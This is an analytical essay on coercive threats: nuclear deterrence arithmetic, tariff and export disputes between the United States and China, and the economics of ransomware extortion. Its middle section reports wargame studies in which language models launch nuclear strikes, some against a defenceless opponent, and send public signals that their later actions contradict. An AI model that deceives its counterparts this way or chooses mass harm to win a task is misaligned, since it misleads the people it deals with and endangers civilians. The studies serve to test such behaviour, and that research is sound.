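A deterrent threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would ruin both sides, because it may greatly reduce the chance of the act it is meant to deter. Suppose a country would lose 30 if a rival invaded its ally, and 100 in a nuclear war. It thinks that without a nuclear threat there is a 50% chance of an invasion over the next decade, so it expects to lose 15. Suppose the threat cuts the chance of invasion to 1%, but an invasion would then have a 20% chance of leading to nuclear war. With the threat, the country expects to lose only 0.44.

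Even an uncertain threat of retaliation can deter an invasion. If the rival would gain 15 from a successful invasion and lose 100 in a nuclear war, a 20% chance of war means that invading would lose it 8 on average. The rival also finds it easy to comply, because it only has to carry on not invading and doesn't have to be seen giving anything up. A compellent threat requires the target to act under pressure, which is more humiliating and invites further demands.

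However, the threatener has to keep weapons ready, and they can go off by mistake without an invasion. On these numbers, the threat still benefits the country that makes it if the added risk of accidental nuclear war is below about 15% per decade. But this counts only that country's losses. Suppose the rival would also lose 100 in a nuclear war, and the rest of the world 800. Counting everyone's losses, and leaving aside whatever the invader would have gained, the policy is worthwhile only if the added risk is below about 1.3% per decade. A government can therefore rationally maintain a deterrent that is far too dangerous from everyone else's point of view. The same is true of any deterrent whose failure would hurt bystanders, including those that some strategists now propose against rival AI projects.

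### Do nuclear weapons help states compel others?

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, found that compellent threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. It used Sechser's data on compellent threats, which had also shown strong states failing surprisingly often. In the raw figures, nuclear-armed states succeeded about a fifth of the time and other states about a third, though the difference mostly disappears after accounting for other factors.

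They suggest two reasons. A state can't easily use nuclear weapons to seize the thing it is demanding, and using them would harm it greatly through condemnation, lost allies and possible retaliation. In the threat game, suppose a threatener would gain 5 if the target gave in and lose 100 by carrying out the threat. The threat is then worth making only if the target gives in more than 95% of the time. A target that works this out has little reason to believe the threat over anything less than a vital interest.

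Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and counted each pair of opponents once from each side, which gave 52 observations. The side with more warheads achieved its basic aims in a little over half of its observations, and the side with fewer did so in about 15%. Kroenig's explanation builds on Schelling's contest of risk. A state with a larger arsenal would still suffer terribly in a nuclear war, but it might suffer less, so it can be willing to run more risk. In the example above, a leader who would lose 50 instead of 100 in a disaster could tolerate a 20% risk instead of 10%.

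These findings could both be right, because they answer different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons makes threats more successful, mostly against targets without them, while Kroenig asked whether having more of them helps against another nuclear power. But the evidence for both findings is weak. Kroenig's 52 observations come from 20 crises, so a few American successes are counted several times. Nuclear-armed states, like other strong threateners, may also fail more often because they can risk asking for more. The Cuban crisis is ambiguous too, because the United States had many times more warheads than the Soviet Union but also had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean, and it made two concessions in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal.

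Russia's threats since 2022 are a more recent test. When President Vladimir Putin launched the full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences greater than any in their history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. In September he said he would use all available means to protect Russian territory and that this was not a bluff. By the end of that month he had declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia. In November 2024 he widened the conditions under which Russia's official doctrine allows nuclear use.

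These threats achieved little as compellence. Ukraine kept fighting and retook Kherson in November 2022, six weeks after Russia claimed to have annexed it. In August 2024 Ukraine sent troops into the Russian region of Kursk. Western governments supplied rocket artillery, then tanks, then F-16 fighters, and in late 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. They increased their support in small steps, much as a threatener can divide a large threat into small ones, so no single step was an obvious occasion for a nuclear war.

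The threats may have worked better as deterrence. No NATO country sent combat troops or tried to enforce a no-fly zone, and President Biden said repeatedly that he wanted to avoid a third world war. But NATO governments had good reason not to fight a nuclear power even without the threats, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threats from that of the arsenal. Some deliveries might have come sooner without the threats, although training and limited stocks also slowed them. The journalist Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that American officials at one point saw a 50% chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon if Ukraine trapped Russian forces around Kherson. Russia withdrew those forces instead. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had publicly opposed nuclear threats a few days earlier, which suggests that Russia could have lost important support by using such a weapon.

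### Payne's simulated crises

All this evidence comes from a small number of human crises, which nobody can rerun. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can play through a crisis as often as a researcher likes. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated crises between two fictional nuclear powers, with a model in charge of each. The powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around the time of the Cuban crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

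On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so each learned the other's choice only afterwards. The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the steps without numbers.

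The side that chose the more aggressive action gained "territory", a general measure of advantage, in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A lead of five points won the game. If neither side reached that, the side that was ahead at the end won. Payne also gave each action at the nuclear level a 5–15% chance of accidentally jumping one to three steps up the ladder. The lowest of these actions was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident.

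Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the others could run for 40. The records below, which exclude games a model played against itself, show that the models performed very differently in the two kinds.

| | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, with deadline | Share of all its games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
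| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and acted with restraint, and its opponents took advantage. When it faced a deadline, the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from deploying nuclear weapons forward to threatening the enemy's cities. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits that it was losing, it acknowledged that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude's public signals were mostly accurate at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it usually escalated further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, and it sometimes described its unpredictability as a tool.

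At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the accident rule raised to the top of the ladder. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had ordered strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. This was Schelling's mechanism, in which a player runs a risk and disaster follows without anyone choosing it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev the day after the U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace to explain that it had been a navigational error and to express regret.

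Payne found that threats and strikes rarely made opponents de-escalate. Models chose tactical nuclear use or a more severe action 28 times, and opponents de-escalated on the next turn only 4 times. The models also issued 285 explicit conditional threats, and opponents de-escalated after 77 of them, or 27%. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, withdrawing or surrendering. The mildest action a model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

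### What the scoring rewarded

The rules gave the models strong reasons to behave this way, so the results are weak evidence that language models are reckless or incapable of compromise. A side that chose a milder action than its opponent lost territory, and making a concession widened the gap. Territory was also zero-sum, so the two sides had nothing to gain jointly by settling. A model could propose a ceasefire, but a game couldn't end in an agreed settlement. The game had no equivalent of Kennedy and Khrushchev's bargain, in which each gave up missiles and both avoided a war.

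The simulation also penalized nuclear war too little. In the threat game, carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off. In this simulation, a nuclear strike wore down both sides' forces but moved territory toward whoever had escalated further, and deaths didn't affect the score. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Threats against cities counted for less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so the scoring rewarded using one. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether these models would carry out a threat at a real loss to themselves, because doing so often brought victory.

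The scenario descriptions also encouraged escalation. In one, hesitating meant annihilation and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, losing meant the execution of the leadership and the end of the nation's independence, so all options had to be considered. In the earlier illustration, a leader who would lose 10 by backing down could tolerate a 10% risk of losing 100 in a disaster. If the leader would lose 90 by backing down, that limit rises to 90%. A model that believed these descriptions would have accepted enormous risks without being unusually aggressive. GPT-5.2 also played one game against itself, in a scenario without a deadline, and neither side went beyond the lowest nuclear step in 40 turns. So at least one of the models could limit escalation when its opponent did the same.

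The sample is also small. Even if the 28 nuclear choices had been independent, 4 de-escalations would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 33%. The count includes threats against cities as well as actual strikes, and it leaves out the most successful strikes, those that ended the game, because no turn followed them. The 73% of conditional threats that failed include cases where the opponent carried on as before. To tell whether the threats had any effect, we would need to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

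The effect of deadlines is more convincing, because GPT-5.2 changed so much and had a clear reason to. On the last turn, the opponent can't retaliate and a reputation for restraint has no further use. But the games with deadlines also used different stories, as Payne acknowledges, which could explain part of the change. Another experiment supports the deadline explanation. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini played a simple repeated game in which each side might attack out of fear of being attacked. When the players knew when the game would end, every game led to conflict.

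### Other tests of language models

In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tested five older models in simulated wargames. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Later tests show more clearly how much escalation depends on the set-up.

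*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for advice on single decisions instead of staging a contest. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about acquiring, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country being advised and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

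The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games partly because each game contains many choices. If each of two players had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, a 15-turn game would have a 45% chance of nuclear use. In Payne's tournament, about 616 choices were followed by another turn, and only 28 of those (4.5%) were at the level of nuclear use or above. The rest of the difference probably reflects the desperate final turns and a scoring system that rewarded escalation.

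Both studies included GPT-5.2, as did a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). In that study, a model advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a fictional board game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win. The prompt contained nothing about civilians or ethics. In one version, the country was already certain to win without a nuclear strike.

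| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | Lead a country for 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, already winning | Choose the last move, with no retaliation possible | 100% of runs in English |

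The same model looks like a pacifist or a warmonger depending on what its task rewards, so none of these rows alone shows its attitude to nuclear war. Touchent's study tested whether a model would destroy a defenceless country to make victory certain. It involved no threat to carry out, because nobody demanded anything of the opponent.

Models responded differently to identical prompts. When victory was already certain, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53%. When a strike was the only way to win, Opus launched in 90% of runs and Sonnet in 97%. Sonnet's rate in the certain-victory case fell from 40% to zero when the prompt was in Japanese. In a follow-up experiment, Touchent kept the prompt in English and varied only the language in which Sonnet had to reason. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to write out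 its analysis in English, up from 40% without that instruction. It launched in 37% when reasoning in Japanese, where it more often brought up the moral cost. Sonnet's decision changed too much with this instruction to reflect a very stable preference.

The benchmark answers also varied between runs. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference could reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues caution against treating it all as bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate less, by at most about 8 percentage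 points. No human experts answered the same questions, so we can't say whether the models are more aggressive than the people they might advise.

The wording of a task also affects how often models escalate in disputes without nuclear weapons. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland in which models chose escalatory actions 10.7% of the time by default, 28.6% after a prompt that emphasised coercion, and 10.9% after one that emphasised binding international law.

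A small wargame described in War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* suggests that goals in particular matter. Two AI players led nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, and they set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They found ways out of the crisis, even after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The designers ran each version only a few times, and the game differed from Payne's in both its open aims and its lack of a menu, so it can't settle which difference mattered. But the result is what one would expect if the aggression came largely from a goal that ruled out compromise.

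A fixed set of answers can also hide a model's willingness to compromise. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with an added option, "None of the above", that let a model propose something else. The models chose this option in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14 arms control cases, they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met, the kind of arrangement that got the missiles out of both Cuba and Turkey.

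## Tariff and export threats between the United States and China

Governments carry out tariff threats much more often than nuclear threats, which they rarely act on. Customs records show some of the damage tariffs do. In the trade dispute that began in early 2025, the United States and China hurt each other badly.

A tariff is a tax on imports, which the importing company pays at the border. During President Donald Trump's first term, the average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from about 3% to 19%, and China's on American goods rose from 8% to 21%. The averages below for later periods come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026). They are approximate and ignore exemptions.

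| | American tariff on Chinese goods | Chinese tariff on American goods |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 39% | 21% |
| April 2025, at the peak | 164% | 146% |
| May 2025 | 49% | 31% |
| November 2025 | 39% | 31% |
| February 2026 | 34% | 31% |
| July 2026 | 36.5% | 31% |

### From the first tariffs to the latest truce

On 1 February 2025, Trump announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, accusing all three of failing to stop the flow of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. A 10% tariff on Chinese goods took effect three days later, and he raised it to 20% on 4 March. China responded each time with tariffs on selected American goods, first on fuel and machinery, then on farm products.

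On 2 April, Trump used a law on economic emergencies to tax nearly all imports at 10%, with higher rates for about 60 trading partners, including 34% for China. His order included a deterrent threat and a promise: he might raise the duties on any partner that retaliated, and might lower them for any partner that moved far enough towards American wishes on trade and security. He quoted both a week later in *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates To Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* (2025), in the Federal Register.

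China retaliated on 4 April with a 34% tariff. It also began requiring licences to export several rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors and missiles. Trump then made a compellent threat to add another 50 percentage points unless China withdrew its tariff within a day. China refused, Trump carried out the threat, and China matched the increase. By 11 April, according to the World Economic Forum's *US-China Trade Policy Timeline 2025*, each side had raised its additional tariff to 125%. With the earlier 20%, the new American tariffs came to 145%. China said it would ignore any further increase, because American goods already had no market in China at such rates.

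Both governments retreated within weeks. After talks in Geneva in May, American officials said the United States would cut its new tariffs from 145% to 30% and China would cut its own to 10% (The Washington Times, 2025). In the joint statement, the United States suspended most of the original 34% for only 90 days (American Presidency Project, 2025). Each side soon accused the other of breaking the agreement. American officials complained that China was holding back rare-earth licences, and Chinese officials objected to new American limits on chip technology. After more talks, the two governments agreed to extend the suspension for another 90 days (White House, *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm*, 2025).

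A second crisis began on 29 September, when the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. On 9 October, China announced rare-earth rules that would have applied even to some products made in other countries. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November, but he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, reached a deal in South Korea two days before the deadline. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China agreed to suspend the new rules, restrict exports of fentanyl ingredients and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028. The United States halved its fentanyl tariff to 10% and suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) reported that the 100% tariff would not go ahead.

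In February 2026, the US Supreme Court held that the emergency law doesn't authorise tariffs, as The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026) explains. The administration turned to a 10% tariff under a law that limits such tariffs to 150 days, and then in July to a 12.5% tariff on Chinese goods, citing forced labour. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. They extended the truce to 10 January 2027 and planned a package of mutual tariff cuts. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) puts the package at $30 billion, while AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) puts it at $60 billion, probably because it adds the two countries' cuts together. Neither government had put the cuts into effect by late November, when the United States proposed a new 20% tariff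 on Chinese goods, saying that China subsidises too much production. China reserved the right to respond.

### How a tariff can benefit the country that imposes it

In the threat game, the threatener loses by carrying out its threat, but a large importer that carries out a tariff threat may not lose. Suppose a country imports 100 units of a good at $10 each, then imposes a tariff of $2 per unit. Because the country is a major customer, foreign sellers cut their price to $9 to keep some of its business. Buyers at home now pay $11, including the tariff, and buy only 80 units.

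The buyers lose $80 by paying a dollar more for each of the 80 units they still buy. They also lose about $10 on the 20 units they give up, which were worth between $10 and $11 each to them. But their government collects $160, so the country gains $70. The foreign sellers lose $90. Carrying out the threat therefore benefits the country that made it but leaves the two countries together $20 worse off.

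If the other country imposes the same tariff on an equal amount of trade in the other direction, each country gains $70 as a buyer and loses $90 as a seller. Each ends up $20 worse off than before the dispute.

| | First country | Second country | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country imposes a tariff, and foreign sellers absorb half | +$70 | −$90 | −$20 |
| First country imposes a tariff, and foreign sellers absorb none | −$20 | $0 | −$20 |
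| Both impose tariffs, and sellers absorb half | −$20 | −$20 | −$40 |

Retaliation removes the first country's gain, which explains why Trump's order threatened anyone who retaliated. Retaliation also reduces the second country's loss from $90 to $20. The second country would therefore want to retaliate even if doing so had no effect on the first country's policy, so Schelling would call an announcement that it will retaliate a warning rather than a threat.

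The middle row assumes that imports fall by the same amount but foreign sellers keep their price at $10. The tariff then hurts only the country that imposes it. With these numbers, the importing country gains if foreign sellers absorb more than about 11% of the tariff. But even a large importer can't gain from a very high tariff. If nobody buys the goods, the government collects nothing and the country loses everything it gained from the trade. The 145% American tariff was probably high enough to nearly end imports of many products.

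China was poorly placed to match the American tariffs because it sells the United States more than four times as much as it buys from it, so it turned to export controls. The US Geological Survey estimates that the United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024. China would give up very little revenue by withholding them, but a car factory that can't get rare-earth magnets has to stop. China could therefore threaten a lot of damage at little loss to itself, the same combination that made the large target in the earlier example attractive to threaten.

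### Who paid, and how much did each side lose?

There is good evidence that American buyers paid the full cost of the first round of tariffs. *The Return to Protectionism* (Fajgelbaum, Goldberg, Kennedy and Khandelwal, 2020) compared products that the United States taxed in 2018 with products it didn't, and found that foreign sellers hadn't lowered their prices. Buyers lost about $51 billion a year, but much of this went to the Treasury and to American producers, who could charge more. The country as a whole lost about $7 billion, or 0.04% of its output. The paper's model implied that the country would have gained about half a billion dollars if other countries hadn't retaliated. Neither total was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the direction matches the large-importer argument.

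Studies of the 2025 tariffs found much the same. *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses changes in import prices to estimate that American firms and consumers bore 94% of the cost from January to August and 86% in November. A study of shipping records by the Kiel Institute in Germany put the share at 96%. By these estimates, foreign sellers absorbed between 4% and 14% of the cost, which is close to the break-even point in the example above. But the break-even point depends on how much trade a tariff prevents, so we can't conclude that the United States broke even. Both studies also cover imports from all countries, and Chinese sellers may have behaved differently.

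Most of this money stayed in the United States, moving from importers and their customers to the government. Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, reports that monthly revenue from all tariffs peaked at more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 and had fallen to $22 billion by March. After the Supreme Court's decision, the government had to refund importers. The ruling invalidated at least $165 billion in duties, according to Buchanan, Simeone and Mayer (2026), in *How Cos. Can Fight Consumers' Tariff Refund Class Actions*. Shoppers who paid higher prices don't automatically get a refund. The waste came from the sales that the tariffs prevented, and refunds can't bring those back.

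Importers paid less than the headline rates. USAFacts' *What is the average US tariff rate* divides the duties collected by the value of the imports. By that measure, the tariff on Chinese goods rose from 10.9% in 2024 to 30.6% in 2025, and was 22.8% in August 2026. Exemptions account for part of the gap between the headline and measured rates. But the measure also leaves out goods that nobody imported because the tariff was too high, so it is a poor guide to the damage.

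American farm exports to China fell 65.7% in 2025, to $8.4 billion, according to Reuters' *China to buy at least $17 billion in US agricultural products annually* (2026). That is a drop of about $16 billion. Farmers lost less than this because they sold some of those crops elsewhere, and the government set aside $12 billion to compensate them.

China's exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, according to Chinese customs data. But its total exports grew, and its trade surplus reached a record of nearly $1.2 trillion. Its exporters found other buyers, perhaps at lower prices.

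Growth in 2025 was stronger than forecasters had expected. In April, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) cut its forecast for the year from 2.7% to 1.8% for the United States, from 4.6% to 4.0% for China, and from 3.3% to 2.8% for the world. The American economy then grew by a little over 2%, China reported 5.0%, and the IMF later put world growth at about 3.3%. The truce prevented some of the expected damage, and heavy investment in AI supported American growth. The tariffs may still have slowed growth in both countries and worldwide.

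The dispute helped some third countries and hurt others. Fajgelbaum and other economists found that many bystander countries exported more of the taxed products after the first round of tariffs, both to the United States and elsewhere. In 2025 Brazilian farmers sold China soybeans that it might otherwise have bought from Americans. The rare-earth controls hurt companies in countries outside the dispute. Suzuki temporarily stopped making one of its cars in Japan, and several European parts makers shut down production lines. This evidence suggests that the tariffs mostly wasted value for the United States and China, with some gains to outsiders, while the export controls came closer to being a loss for everyone.

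### Retaliating and conceding

When Trump raised the tariff rate on Chinese goods to 125% on 9 April, he suspended the higher rates on all other trading partners for 90 days. He explained in the order that more than 75 partners had approached the United States to negotiate. More than 20 eventually struck deals or agreed to open their markets, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). Japan, for example, promised to invest $550 billion in the United States.

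The last column below gives the emergency tariffs that applied before the Supreme Court's ruling, as listed in Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The 15% rates include ordinary duties, and the other rates are added to ordinary duties.

| | Rate announced on 2 April 2025 | Response | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 34%, on top of an earlier 20% | Retaliated | 20% |
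| European Union | 20% | Prepared to retaliate, then made a deal | 15% |
| Japan | 24% | Made a deal | 15% |
| South Korea | 25% | Made a deal | 15% |
| Vietnam | 46% | Made a deal | 20% |

China ended up with about the same new tariff as Vietnam and promised much less than Japan did. But it faced tariffs of 145% for a month, and most of the tariffs from Trump's first term still apply to its goods.

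We can't tell whether Trump raised the tariffs on China because it was powerful or because it fought back. China was the most powerful country on the list, and he carried out his harshest threat against it, which seems to support the claim that threateners more often carry out their threats against powerful targets. But China also refused most openly, and Trump had said in advance that he would punish retaliation.

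The European Union's economy is about as large as China's, so it had about as much to lose, but it made concessions. China therefore differed in its ability to resist, not in how much it had to lose. It controlled most of the world's supply of refined rare earths and didn't depend on American protection, while European governments needed American help against Russia. China also depended less on the American market. In 2024 the United States bought about 15% of China's goods exports, compared with about a fifth of the EU's and at least three-quarters of Canada's and Mexico's.

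The demands differed as well. The Washington Examiner's *A timeline of the US-China trade war* (2025) recounts that Canada and Mexico won a delay in February 2025 by promising to do more at their borders, while the tariff on China went ahead. Trump imposed the tariffs on Canada and Mexico a month later anyway, then exempted much of their trade. He wanted Brazil to drop the prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, which the Brazilian government couldn't easily have done. Brazil refused, and Trump raised the tariff on many of its goods to 50%. Switzerland, which like Brazil is not powerful compared with China, didn't retaliate at all and still faced a 39% tariff for several months.

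Domestic politics also made a quiet settlement harder. Both American parties favour a tough policy towards China, and President Biden kept many of the tariffs from Trump's first term. Xi had reason to avoid appearing to yield to an ultimatum.

The October crisis counts against the claim more directly. China was just as powerful as before, but Trump didn't carry out his threat of a 100% tariff. By then China had shown that it could shut foreign factories. The comparison between countries supports the narrower conclusion that threateners carry out more threats against targets willing to fight back. They may carry out fewer once they have seen how much harm such a target can do.

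### Why did they escalate?

Private information, in Fearon's sense, fits the events of April best, because neither government knew how much the other would endure. On 8 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that China was playing with "a pair of twos", because it sold so much more to the United States than it bought. He was judging China's strength by its ability to impose tariffs, although China had restricted rare earth exports four days earlier. Within five weeks both sides had seen enough damage to cut their tariffs, and Bessent said that neither wanted a decoupling. When they threatened each other again in October, they settled before the deadline.

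This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because China had announced its rare-earth controls publicly. The United States may have misjudged facts that were available to everyone. But it couldn't have known how long China would keep the controls in place once Chinese exporters began to suffer.

Domestic motives explain the lower, lasting tariffs better. Trump wanted revenue and more manufacturing at home, and his administration kept tariffs on countries that had met its demands. After the Supreme Court struck those tariffs down, the administration proposed rebuilding many of them at similar rates. A government that wants a tariff for its own sake has little reason to give it up in exchange for a concession. But these motives can't explain a tariff of 145%, which would raise little revenue if it stopped most of the trade. Domestic politics later worked against tariffs. Democrats won the midterm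 elections in November 2026 partly by campaigning on the cost of living. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, reports that Trump said at his meeting with Xi that month that he would ask China to do more for American farmers.

Commitment problems help explain why the two governments have reached only short truces. China fell far short of the purchases it promised in a 2020 deal, so American officials have reason to doubt its new promises. After the Beijing summit, the White House listed commitments on rare earths that the Chinese commerce ministry's statement didn't mention, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. China also has reason to doubt American promises. The tariff proposed in November 2026 would stay within the truce's 20% cap, but the truce expires in January, and American trade officials wrote that the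 rate should be nearer 40% if not for the negotiations. Both sides have suspended many of their measures instead of repealing them, so either could reinstate them quickly.

Powell's argument about shifting power might apply here too, though China's behaviour in 2026 doesn't fit it very well. China's leverage over the United States will weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, which could give it a reason to use that leverage while it lasts. But according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир'я до 2027 року*, which relays a Bloomberg report, American officials first considered extending the truce by three to six months, while China wanted a longer period of stability. Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, wasn't worried by the two months they agreed on, because he didn't think the United States could replace Chinese rare earths in that time.

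## Ransomware, and extortion by AI systems

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can read them without a secret key, which the criminals then offer to sell. The criminals give up almost nothing when they carry out a threat, unlike a government that imposes a tariff and loses some of its own trade.

Backups made ransomware less profitable, because victims who could restore their own files would pay much less for a decryption key. According to *Hello, won't you tell me your name?* (2025), a study of how criminals abuse an anonymous file-sharing system, gangs responded by copying sensitive files before encrypting them and threatening to publish the copies. Security researchers call this double extortion. Some gangs now steal data without encrypting anything.

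### Withholding a key and publishing data

A gang that encrypts files does much of the harm before it demands anything. The victim's computers stop working, and every day without them costs money. If the victim refuses to pay, the gang only has to withhold the key, which takes no effort, so the victim has no reason to doubt the threat. The victim may doubt that the key will work, but the gang can ease that doubt by unlocking a few files for free.

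Publishing stolen data takes a gang little effort. Once the gang has the data, almost any chance of payment makes a demand worthwhile. Publication also shows later victims what happens to those who refuse. If it makes each of the gang's next 20 victims one percentage point more likely to pay $200,000, it is worth $40,000 to the gang on average, even if it costs the current victim and its customers $2 million. Because the gang gains by publishing, Schelling would call its announcement that it will publish a warning rather than a threat.

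Both sides would still do better if the victim paid $100,000 and the gang kept the files private. But nobody can prove they have deleted every copy of a file. PowerSchool, an American company that stores school records, paid thieves after a break-in in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed them deleting the data. In May 2025, someone used the same data to try to extort money from school districts.

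Such doubts lower the value of paying. If publication would cost a victim $1 million, and the victim thinks paying would reduce the chance of publication from 90% to 50%, then paying is worth at most $400,000 to it.

### What makes victims pay

Some of the best evidence on individual attacks comes from the Netherlands. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023, drawn from the files of the police and of an incident response firm, a company that helps victims recover. About a quarter of the victims (119) paid.

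Backups mattered most. Victims with fully working backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay, while partial or damaged backups were not detectably better than none. GÉANT's *University of Twente maps decision making process for ransomware victims*, a summary of an earlier analysis of the same attacks, reports that victims with recoverable backups were 27.4 times less likely to pay. That figure is probably an odds ratio, but the effect is very large either way.

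Insured victims weren't significantly more likely to pay, but when they did, they paid 2.8 times as much as uninsured victims. Meurs and his co-authors suggest that insurance makes both paying and refusing easier, since a policy may cover the ransom as well as the business lost by refusing. Organisations that buy insurance may also depend more on their computers.

Ransoms were 5.5 times higher when the attackers had stolen data, according to Help Net Security's *What makes ransomware victims less likely to pay up?* Of the victims whose data was stolen, 40% paid, compared with 25% of the others. This difference in payment rates wasn't statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other factors.

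Larger victims paid little extra. In the earlier analysis, 1% more revenue was associated with a 0.12% higher ransom. At that rate, a company with ten times the revenue would pay about a third more, whereas the large target in the earlier example paid ten times as much as the small one. Revenue may be a poor measure of what a company stands to lose, and larger companies may pay more for other reasons, such as being insured. Attackers may also not know how rich a victim is until they start negotiating. Still, this is evidence against assuming that ransoms grow in proportion to the target's size.

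The researchers also examined transcripts of 237 negotiations with 23 gangs. None of the victims who stopped within ten messages paid, while about 45% of those who exchanged more than 50 did. Victims who want to pay probably talk for longer, so we can't conclude that talking makes them pay. The gang LockBit gave few discounts and got paid in 7% of its negotiations. Akira, Conti and REvil usually gave larger discounts and got paid in about a third of theirs. This fits Fearon's account of private information, in which a side that asks for too much risks getting nothing.

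Comparing payments with losses requires rougher numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that 30% of victims pay and that they pay $550,000 on average, which comes to $165,000 per attack. It puts the most likely cost of recovery at $650,000. On these estimates, victims spend about four dollars on recovery for every dollar the attackers collect. Victims who pay still face some of this cost, because they have to clean and rebuild their systems.

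### How much gangs now collect

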